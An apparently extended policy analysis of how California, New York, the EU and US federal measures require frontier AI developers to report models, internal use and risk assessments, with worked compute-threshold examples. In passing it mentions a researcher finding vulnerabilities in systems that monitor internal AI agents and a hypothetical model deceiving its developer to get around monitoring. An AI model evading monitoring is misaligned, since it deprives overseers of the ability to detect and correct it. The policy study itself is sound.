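Charnock and colleagues want earlier and fuller information, and their proposal does not depend on a power to stop anything. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) takes a similar position on different grounds. It argues that regulation should apply to large developers instead of to particular models or uses, and that regulation's main task for now may be to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. Someone who does not trust officials to control research could accept both positions.

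The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, takes the reverse position. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that it would force developers of the most powerful systems to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. This would give the federal government far more power than either state has. But the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on releasing a model without complying does not apply to a model that stays in the developer's custody.

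The bill gives officials the right to request code, training data and model weights, and Kwon and Casper think this arguably covers internal systems too. But officials must know whom to ask, and nothing in the bill would alert them to a company that had built a powerful model for its own use. Kwon and Casper think such a company could go undetected for years unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

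| | Officials can only read what they receive | Officials can also act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty tied to release | SB 53's transparency report | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill |
| Duty extends to internal use | SB 53's internal-use summary; the filing Charnock and colleagues propose | RAISE Act 2.0; ARI's 2026 framework |

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced RAISE Act 2.0 in New York at the end of October 2026. According to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would require companies to report quarterly on how much of their AI research is automated, and to give notice within 72 hours of a significant increase in a model's risk. DIGIT could respond by limiting the computing power a developer uses. The bill would cover any company that had spent over $1 billion developing frontier models in three years, including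 laboratories that have no product to sell yet.

ARI (2026) proposed something similar at the federal level in August. Developers would file confidential quarterly disclosures on the automation of AI research and report material changes within four business days. Private verifiers might help check companies, but only the government could impose binding consequences.

The arguments are independent, but the powers work better together. An official who can inspect any model still needs to know which models exist, and a company that expects no consequences has less reason to file carefully. According to an article in Lawfare, in June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily barred worldwide access to Mythos and the release of an OpenAI model, even though developers were sharing models with the government only voluntarily. Officials can act without a regular source of information, but they have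 to rely on whatever they happen to have heard.

### Whether officials could judge what they receive

One objection to both arguments is that state agencies lack the staff. DIGIT appointed its first full-time employee in September 2026, and Cal OES mostly deals with wildfires and earthquakes. If filings become longer and more frequent, the few busy people who read them could misread more. Kwon and Casper, who favour better oversight, list the need for technical expertise among its main drawbacks.

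One reply is that governments can pay for expertise. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. New York's research centre at Binghamton has $55 million in donations and capital, The Paypers reports. But the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget. If so, it may be unable to help DIGIT with the confidential summaries, where the office probably most needs a specialist's opinion.

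RAISE Act 2.0 would instead rely on independent examiners with state licences. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as company researchers, so that companies cannot "run circles around them". A few skilled people can find a lot if a company gives them access. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

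Other industries suggest that the problem is solvable. Kwon and Casper note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, and that drug companies send the Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols before testing begins. Both agencies employ many specialists, however, so the comparison shows that a government can eventually build this kind of oversight, but not that California or New York could do so next year.

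A regulator's lack of staff is a much better argument against giving it power to act than against requiring early notice. A filing that nobody understands stays in the archive, where someone may understand it later. But an official with power over models who misunderstands a filing may stop harmless work, or let a dangerous model through and make it look approved. Someone concerned about staffing could reasonably support earlier notice now and wait until the agency is competent before giving it more authority.

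### Whether a duty to report assessments discourages them

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require summaries only of assessments that a company has made, so they could discourage companies from doing the assessments the laws are meant to reveal.

A company that writes an assessment must summarise it for the state, and a materially false summary can cost the company up to $1 million in California. If the model later causes harm, the assessment may also become evidence that the company knew about the danger. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise engineers to ask narrower questions, or to discuss the risk without calling the discussion an assessment.

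Giving officials more power would strengthen companies' incentive not to look for risks, because they would have more to lose by finding one. Under SB 53, an alarming assessment leads only to a confidential summary, but under a law like RAISE Act 2.0, it might lead the state to cut the company's computing power. This incentive is the only point on which the argument for more power works against the argument for earlier notice.

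The two state laws partly address this problem. They require a large developer to follow its own framework, so skipping an assessment it promised there is a violation. But a company worried about its filings could promise very few assessments.

Companies also have their own reasons to check a new model for dangers. They do not want it to sabotage their code or leak their secrets, and some of their employees would object if nobody checked. These motives are probably enough to make the most careful developers check honestly, but they are weaker for a company that is behind its competitors and wants to start using a new model immediately.

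A better solution is to require the filing whether or not the company has made an assessment. RAISE Act 2.0 and ARI propose quarterly figures on automated research, which would be due even if the company had never studied the risk. Kwon and Casper suggest triggers based on the total computing used to run a model or on how the model is used, for example if it does work the company relies on or has access to sensitive infrastructure. A company cannot avoid such a trigger by declining to investigate, though officials would often need its help to confirm that the trigger had been met.

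RAISE Act 2.0 does not completely avoid this problem. Its 72-hour notice requirement is triggered by a significant increase in a model's risk, and a company may learn of an increase only by testing for it. The bill's annual outside audits would help, since an auditor could ask why the company had stopped testing. A senior officer would also have to certify the filings, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, and would therefore have a personal reason to ask what the company had chosen not to measure.

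## The view that state notices should give way to federal or voluntary arrangements

Other critics think the federal government should collect this information instead of the states, either under a single law or through voluntary cooperation. They argue that a handful of companies build frontier models and sell them across the country, and that the gravest risks concern national security, which is the federal government's job.

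### The case for one federal channel

The best argument for this view is that federal agencies can interpret the information better than state agencies can. If a company finds that its model is good at breaking into computer networks, officials need to know whether foreign governments can already do the same, and much of that knowledge is secret. Staff at Cal OES or DIGIT would not normally have access to it, but the National Security Agency (NSA) does, and it also employs people who look for software flaws full-time.

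A second argument is that a company trains one model for the whole country, so a state that changes how the model is trained changes it for everyone. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation compares AI with pig farming. Farmers can build special pens to satisfy California, but training a second frontier model for one state could cost a billion dollars. This is a serious objection to a law like SB 1047, which would have regulated how developers built their models. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to file, because a company can send two states different documents about the same model.

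The third argument is about duplicated paperwork. In *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation*, a critique for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar grants that New York pared back its original bill to copy California's definitions. But the same companies come under both laws, and complying with one does not count as complying with the other. New York also sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, requires companies to disclose their owners and charges them for the cost of oversight. Omaar calls the result a "compliance tax" that moves money from safety research to administration.

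Omaar also argues that either California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is too slow or New York's 72-hour deadline is needless. But both deadlines could be reasonable, and trying both is a good way to find out which produces more useful reports. Omaar has a related worry that each state is fixing a provisional judgement in law, but New York rewrote its Act within three months of the governor signing it.

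Many of these critics want Congress to override the state laws with a federal one, which is known as preemption. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono argues that a federal framework must be "a unifying, preemptive statute" to help consumers and industry. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin compares state AI rules to the tolls that slowed shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany.

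People can favor a federal law without objecting to the rules the states chose. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then preempt the states. Daniel Didech, an Illinois legislator, told reporters that he would prefer strong federal rules to 50 state laws but that federal inaction had left the states with no choice, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming*. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

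### How much of the paperwork is duplicated

Suppose a large frontier developer releases a model in both states, uses it internally in both, and wants to write as little as possible.

| Document | Could one version serve both states? | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Yes | Nothing that matters, and the company publishes it only once |
| Frontier AI framework | Yes | New York wants the ten subjects described "in detail" |
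| Internal-use summary | Usually | Two recipients, and different rules on the schedule |
| Critical safety incident report | Usually | 72 hours in New York, 15 days in California |
| Disclosure statement | No | California has no equivalent |

The first two documents involve little duplication, because the company posts them on its website, and if they satisfy New York, they should also satisfy California.

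The internal-use summary is the clearest case in which a developer could send the same document to both states. California lets a developer choose any reasonable schedule, so it can tell Cal OES in writing that it will file on New York's dates. The developer might still prefer to write two versions, because New York's Act does not cover a model with no connection to the state and the New York summary could leave such a model out. It might also tell DIGIT less because DIGIT can pass summaries to other government bodies.

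An incident report that meets New York's three-day deadline will normally meet California's 15-day deadline too. But the company may know little after three days, and its lawyers may want to use the remaining time to write a fuller account for California. The company would then file two reports, partly by choice.

Only the disclosure statement has no counterpart. Omaar is right that it is an extra burden but overstates it a little, because the 5% ownership threshold applies only to privately held companies. Omaar also writes that New York divides its costs by company size, but the Act does not specify this. The complaint that New York has adopted different "thresholds, triggers, and oversight assumptions" is hard to reconcile with Omaar's own observation that the two laws share their compute and revenue thresholds.

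The duplication therefore probably costs companies of this size little. In 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that its own quarterly reporting scheme, which required more than either state does, would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies covered, or $1.5 million at $300 an hour. However, a company that sends the same false statement to California and New York could face a penalty of up to $1 million in each state.

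Others who have compared the laws find them more consistent than Omaar does. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that New York's Act "harmonizes directly with existing rules". OpenAI described the three state laws as the beginnings of a "de facto national framework" and published a governance framework designed to fit all of them, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, so it was not looking for reasons to complain.

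The broader claim that states are overwhelming AI companies with conflicting rules rests mostly on other laws. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cites a count of 276 state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, of which only 33 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. CBS News reported that Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said conflicting state laws would hurt start-ups. The heavier duties for frontier models do not apply to start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue, though her point may hold for laws on chatbots.

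The duplication argument is stronger as a prediction. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, New York's legislators have proposed RAISE Act 2.0, and California's governor wants state safety standards. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers. If each state adds its own audit rules, a single document will no longer satisfy all of them. Even then, a federal law could not reduce the filings to one for companies that sell in Europe, because they would still have to notify the European Commission.

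### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic's announcement of Mythos alarmed officials. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) writes that the order "encourages—but does not require" developers to give the government early access to their models.

The order applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the NSA designates in consultation with other officials, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. The order does not define these models by training compute, as the state laws do. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the agencies' tasks, which include developing a classified process for benchmarking models and designing the voluntary framework for access, both by 1 August 2026.

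Under that framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". That access would come with protections for trade secrets and against leaks by insiders. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the developer and the government may also choose those partners together. For example, if a company wants banks and hospitals to start testing a model on 1 July, officials could have it from 1 June.

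The length of that window was a compromise. The Emirati newspaper Aletihad (2026) reported that a draft allowed up to 90 days and that companies wanted 14. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the final text as narrower than the version he was due to sign then. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic praised the final order.

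The order offers officials access to the model itself, which neither state law does. A tester at the NSA can try to make a model attack a copy of a real network, while an official at Cal OES can only read what the company wrote about its own tests. The Commerce Department already had a voluntary programme of this kind. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

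The order would leave gaps, though, if it replaced the state filings. It is mainly about cybersecurity, and Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that it gives no specifics on safety testing. The access window is also defined as a period before release to trusted partners, so it might never open for a model that a company keeps for its own engineers. California and New York at least ask for summaries of the risks from such models. In late November, Tam listed a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations among the administration's voluntary measures. This suggests that the agencies have set one up, but it is unclear how many models developers have submitted.

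The order does not require states to drop their notices, since a company can lend its model to the NSA and still send a summary to Cal OES. National security is also a state and local concern in practice. If a model helps someone attack hospitals or water systems in Los Angeles, state and local agencies will have to deal with the consequences, so they have their own reasons to want a warning.

### The White House accord

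On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

- technical controls that monitor what a model can do during training and use, and stop it from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
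- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The third promise goes further than SB 53 or the RAISE Act, neither of which requires an outside audit. But the accord does not name an auditor or specify a testing method, and it leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves. It creates no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

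The main problem with relying on the accord for notice is that the auditors report to the company's board. None of the four layers involves telling a government that a model exists or what its tests found. The accord could make companies safer, but it could not replace a filing, because officials would receive no report. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories accept that it might later be sensible to make these controls compulsory by law.

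### The draft House bill and its successor

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It would write much of the states' approach to frontier models into federal law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies differences, including a revenue threshold for all "frontier developers". A developer below the threshold would be exempt from duties that the state laws now impose, such as publishing a basic transparency report.

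The draft would also preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the ban. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the draft defines development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment", and says the ban could therefore cover the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The definition would affect the filings unevenly. The internal-use summary would be most at risk, because it often concerns what a company does with a model before anyone else can use it. A duty to report an incident involving a released model would probably survive. The transparency report is a less clear case. It is due at deployment, which suggests that it would survive, but most of what a large developer must put in it describes earlier tests. New York might lose its power to require a registration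 statement from a company that only develops models but keep that power over one that deploys them.

Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, thinks Congress should fix the draft. His *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it preempts so much. The public would lose little if Congress replaced state duties with equivalent federal ones, but for three years states could not respond to a danger the federal law had missed. Fiefia made the same objection at a panel in December, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

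Obernolte and Trahan now have a bill with different wording, the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the bill would bar "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. If "new" means obligations that states adopt after the bill passes, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would survive, but RAISE Act 2.0 might not.

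On 19 November, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would stand if it protected people more than the federal one. This would meet Bullock's and Fiefia's main concern, but it would give up much of what companies want from preemption. New York could argue that its 72-hour deadline was more protective than a longer federal one, and companies would again face two deadlines. Courts could also take years to decide which laws were more protective. Matt Schruers, who heads Stokes's trade group, said at the December panel that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach", which a floor would not guarantee.

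None of this was law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends in January, so its unfinished bills will lapse and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. That is well short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a presidential veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules. The threat could also result in no law at all, which would leave the state filings in place.

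### Federal challenges to the state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and a second attempt, through a defence bill, failed later that year. The administration has also tried to limit these laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

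The threat did not stop the frontier laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois followed in July 2026. The threat's effect on other states is less clear. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by 1 July, down from 39 at the same point in 2025, but found no simple link to the broadband money at stake.

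The Justice Department and xAI both went to court over Colorado's AI Act, a broader law. Colorado replaced the Act in May 2026, before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's account of the federal campaign, published at the end of November, mentions no suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law in this way. The preemption theory looks especially weak against state filing requirements for frontier models, because no federal disclosure scheme covers those models and a voluntary framework gives a state law little to conflict with.

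### What happens when a voluntary arrangement ends

The standard objection to voluntary arrangements is that either side can withdraw. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and the permanent reporting rule that Commerce had proposed under that order never took effect. Trump or a later president could revoke Executive Order 14409 just as quickly. Getting rid of SB 53 would take a vote of California's legislature, an act of Congress or a court ruling.

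Companies can also leave voluntary arrangements. A developer that dislikes a model's test results can decline to offer it to the NSA, and a signatory of the accord can drop its outside auditor without paying a fine. Officials would most want to know about the developers that are most likely to opt out. Cooperation also depends on a company's relations with the administration in office. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove Anthropic from military work, though other agencies, including the NSA, kept working with it, according to Insurance Journal.

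Defenders of voluntary arrangements can answer that companies have good reasons to stay in them. Companies want government customers and warnings about foreign hackers, and they know that a scandal would strengthen the case for binding rules. These reasons may well hold while relations are good and tests go well, but they are weakest when a company is about to release a profitable model that has just done badly in a test.

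State law can also make some voluntary promises harder to drop. If a company writes the accord's outside audits into its frontier AI framework, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require it to carry them out as long as the framework includes them. The company could still remove the promise, but it would have to publish and explain the change.

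## Whether the duties are triggered early enough and by the right models

Under the EU's rule, the Commission can learn of a large model before training starts, but officials in California and New York may not learn of the same model under their state laws until months after the company's staff begin to use it.

### One model under three laws

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second would deliver this much at 40% of its peak. The guidelines from the European Commission give a general formula for such estimates:

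training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved.

Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day. The run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 2.9 days and the states' threshold of 10^26 after about 29 days. If the company plans a total of 5 × 10^26, training takes about 145 days.

The company has staff in California and New York, enough revenue to count as a large frontier developer, and plans to sell the model in Europe as well.

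| Date | What happens | What the company must file or publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | Company settles on 5 × 10^26 operations | Nothing yet, but the EU's two weeks begin |
| 15 July 2026 | Company is still preparing the run | EU notice, with the compute estimate |
| 1 August 2026 | Training starts | Nothing |
| 3 August 2026 | Run passes 10^25 operations | Nothing more |
| 29 August 2026 | Run passes 10^26 operations | Nothing |
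| 23 December 2026 | Training ends | Nothing |
| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act takes effect | New York disclosure statement, which need not mention the model |
| 2 January 2027 | Company finishes assessing the risks of internal use, and engineers start using the model | Nothing yet |
| 31 March 2027 | First quarter ends | California summary, if the company files at the end of each quarter |
| 30 April 2027 | Engineers are still using the model | New York summary |
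| 1 June 2027 | Release | Transparency report, which serves both states |

The EU notice is due 17 days before training starts and more than ten months before release. If the company claimed that it did not know its total training compute in advance, the notice would still be due by 17 August at the latest, because the run crosses the EU's threshold on its third day. About a tenth of the training would be done by then.

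Advance notice matters more when a training run is slow. With 1,000 of the same chips, the company would need about 289 days to reach 10^25 operations. If it could wait until then to notify the Commission, the Commission might not learn of the run for most of a year.

Crossing the states' threshold on 29 August triggers no filing, but it may affect which versions of the model the state laws cover. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If engineers tested a version saved on day 19 of such a run, after about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, the company could argue that this version was not yet a frontier model and that a summary need not include any assessment of it. But the Act also refers to a developer that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which suggests that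 an unfinished model can already be one. This uncertainty affects only the first month of this run, but it would affect more than four-fifths of the training for a company planning 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

### How long the states may wait

New York's deadline depends on when in the quarter a company finishes its assessment. Guidance from the Department of Financial Services, as National Law Review describes it, allows 30 days after the end of each quarter. An assessment finished on 2 January 2027 would be due to DIGIT by 30 April, 118 days later, and one finished on 31 March would also be due by 30 April, 30 days later. If the company finished on 1 April, the deadline would be 30 July, two months after the model's release in the example.

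California's default is simply every three months. If the company files on the last day of each quarter, Cal OES receives the January assessment's summary after 88 days, a month before New York does. It could receive a summary of an assessment finished on 31 March the same day. New York has more control over the schedule than California, but on the default schedules it can end up with the older news. (A company could also give California a slower schedule, in which case this advantage disappears.)

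None of these dates depends on how serious the finding is. If the model deceived its developer in January to get around monitoring, and this materially increased catastrophic risk, the company would have 72 hours to report the incident to New York. If the company had only predicted in an assessment that month that the model could do this, the state might not receive the assessment until the end of April.

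Collecting assessments in quarterly batches lets a small office plan its reading and lets a company combine several assessments in one document. But the company has already done most of the work when it finishes an assessment, so requiring a summary within, say, two weeks would add little to its costs. New York could cut the lag in the example from 118 days to 88 without a new law by dropping the extra 30 days, which come from the guidance and not from the Act.

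The lag also starts when the company finishes its assessment, which may be long after engineers first use the model. The state laws set no deadline for finishing the assessment.

### How long companies use models before release

Whether 118 days is a long lag depends partly on how soon the company releases the model. Suppose engineers start using the model on 2 January, the day the company finishes its assessment.

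| Release date | California summary, 31 March | New York summary, 30 April |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February, after six weeks | 46 days after release | 76 days after release |
| 2 April, after three months | 2 days before release | 28 days after release |
| 2 July, after six months | 93 days before release | 63 days before release |

There is little public evidence on how long companies use models internally before releasing them. The clearest figure is for GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months before release. AI Frontiers reported only that companies keep their models internal for months, and Anthropic's statement about its internal use of Claude Mythos gives no starting date. No public source appears to record the date of first internal use across models, and none of the three laws requires companies to publish it.

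GPT-4 may also be a poor guide to current practice, since it came out in early 2023, when OpenAI had fewer close rivals. The research organisation Epoch AI argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that competition, especially from Anthropic's coding models, left OpenAI too little time to train GPT-5 on a larger scale. A company under such pressure also has reason to shorten the period before release. But a company might keep a model internal for longer because it is useful for research or too dangerous to sell.

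A long interval before release is not reassuring either if the danger comes from internal use itself. If only the company's staff had the model for six months, New York could be without a summary for nearly two-thirds of that time.

The missing dates would be easy to collect. If each transparency report gave the day staff first used the model for ordinary work, a year of reports would show how often state summaries arrive after release, though not whether the delay causes any harm.

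The best evidence for an earlier deadline would be a case in which a company identified a risk and that risk led to an incident before the company's summary was due. Investigators would need the dates of both the assessment and the incident. If the company had never noticed the risk, an earlier deadline would not have helped, and the fault would lie with its testing. Officials would also have to show that they could have done something useful with an earlier summary, such as warning a hospital network or calling in federal specialists. An earlier deadline would make little difference if Cal OES and DIGIT do not read the summaries.

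The lag would matter less if companies sent alarming assessments to officials immediately, whatever the deadline. The agencies could check this by comparing the date on each assessment with the date they received its summary, and could publish the average delay without naming any company.

### When compute and capability come apart

The model in the example uses fifty times the EU's compute threshold and five times the states', so the company could not plausibly dispute that it exceeds both, even allowing for a large error in the count. Compute is a worse trigger for models that are unusually capable for the compute they use, and developers can build such models in several ways.

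One is to use more compute in the later stages of training. Language models first learn from huge amounts of text in pre-training, then go through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train "reasoning" models that made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

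Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example of a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, which the new methods might match with $20 million and $2 million. It warns that this tenfold cut in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the test. If the estimate is roughly right, a developer that once needed 2 × 10^26 operations could get the same performance from about 2.2 × 10^25. That model would still be above the EU's threshold, but California's and New York's laws would no longer cover it.

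The laws give equal weight to computing operations in pre-training and post-training, although one in post-training can add much more capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that early rules relied on pre-training compute while reinforcement learning was growing in importance. That warning only partly applies here, since both state laws count reinforcement learning and the Commission counts all compute that adds to a model's capabilities.

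The fall in compute at the frontier may have been temporary. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up much of the compute budget. The largest companies would then stay well above the thresholds. But developers with less money can keep using the cheaper training method, and are the most likely to end up just below 10^26 operations.

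Model size was an unreliable guide to ability, even when comparing models from rival companies. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

### Distillation

A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. The small model gains some of the larger model's abilities without the cost of developing them from scratch.

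The Commission's method of counting training compute produces some odd results. It excludes the compute used to train the larger "parent" model but includes the compute used to generate non-public training data, even data the developer throws away.

Suppose a company uses a 500-billion-parameter model to write a trillion tokens of text, then trains a 50-billion-parameter model on that text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so writing the text takes 10^24 operations. Training the smaller model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 3 × 10^23. The total is 1.3 × 10^24, about an eighth of the EU's threshold, even if the larger model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train.

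Now suppose the company generates ten trillion tokens and keeps only the best trillion. The smaller model is the same size and trains on the same amount of text, but its compute total rises to 1.03 × 10^25, just enough to require a notice. There is some reason to count the extra compute, since better selection may well make the model more capable, but it is a strange way to decide which distilled models require a notice. The company could also exclude the compute used to generate the text by making that text publicly accessible.

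The Commission may cover some of these cases because it treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. It mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. A distilled version might therefore share the original model's systemic-risk status, but the Commission would still not get a new notice.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million, if their capabilities were similar to the larger model's, according to Mondaq. The March 2026 amendments removed this rule. Even the old rule would not have covered the first model in the example. At the speed assumed above, that model needs about 900,000 hours of chip time, which would cost about $2.7 million at $3 an hour.

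### Efficiency, and compute spent after training

Better methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this as a basic weakness of fixed thresholds. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that took 5 × 10^26 operations in 2026 could be matched with less than 10^26 in early 2029 and less than 10^25 by about 2032. After a little over two years, developers could release a model with that level of ability without having to notify the states.

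Whether a compute threshold near the frontier is enough depends on the purpose of the notice. Officials can use it to learn when somebody is about to build a model more capable than any before it, but not to identify everyone who has a model with a particular dangerous ability, because later developers will reach the same ability with less compute. Epoch AI found that any ability that appears at the frontier is likely to be widely available in less than a year, partly because small open models catch up quickly. A government worried that models could help people make biological weapons would want to know about these later developers too.

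Finally, inference scaling can make a model more capable without further training, for instance if its user has it attempt a problem a hundred times and picks the best answer. None of that compute counts towards the thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Pistillo and Villalobos list four ways to get frontier abilities from a model below the threshold: using more than the optimal amount of inference compute, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and enlarging an existing model.

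Some of these routes are less useful for avoiding the state laws than they look. If a company enlarges or fine-tunes its own model, New York counts the original training run as well as the later work. The law is less clear when a company starts from someone else's model, because it counts modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" without specifying whose original run to include.

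*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could restrain AI development, points out that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. The need for large clusters matters less for a duty to notify than for a ban, because a company that spreads its training over ten sites must still add up the operations. But if the company does not report, scattered sites make the omission harder to detect. Both kinds of rule depend on the assumption that smaller models are safe, which gets weaker as methods improve.

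Outsiders can seldom check a company's count of operations. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^26 operations for Claude Opus 4, but it calls that figure speculative and gives a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The model could therefore be above or below the American threshold. Neither state requires the company to publish its count.

### Other triggers

*Frontier AI Auditing* compares thresholds based on compute, revenue and spending, and notes that these are the common ones in regulation. Lawmakers could also use test results or the way a company uses its model, as some proposals in earlier sections would. These triggers differ in how early they can apply and whether they would cover the cheaper distilled model.

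| Trigger | When it could first apply to the 5 × 10^26 model | Would it cover the distilled model? |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training compute | 1 July 2026, when the company settles its plan | No |
| Developer's revenue or spending | Before the company plans the model | Yes, but only if its developer is large enough |
| Results of capability tests | Autumn 2026, if the company tests unfinished versions | Yes, if somebody tests it and it passes the chosen score |
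| Substantial internal use | 2 January 2027 | Yes, if staff use it for the listed kinds of work |

A spending threshold would have worked better for GPT-5 than one based on training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while the compute used for the final training run of its flagship model probably fell. Most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments, which the Commission does not count if their only contribution to a model is what researchers learn from them. Spending is therefore a better sign of which companies are working at the frontier. But it does not show which model should trigger a notification or when, and a spending threshold would miss a small company that copies a large one cheaply.

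Capability tests are the trigger closest to what governments care about, but they are the easiest to manipulate, because a company can test too little or stop just short of the score that requires a filing. They also cannot apply before a model is trained.

*Beyond Training* concludes that compute thresholds still help identify models that may be highly capable, but do not govern what happens after training. That seems right. Planned compute is the only trigger in the table that gives officials a date for a particular model before it exists. Dropping it because it misses distilled models would remove the earliest notice that any of the three laws provides.

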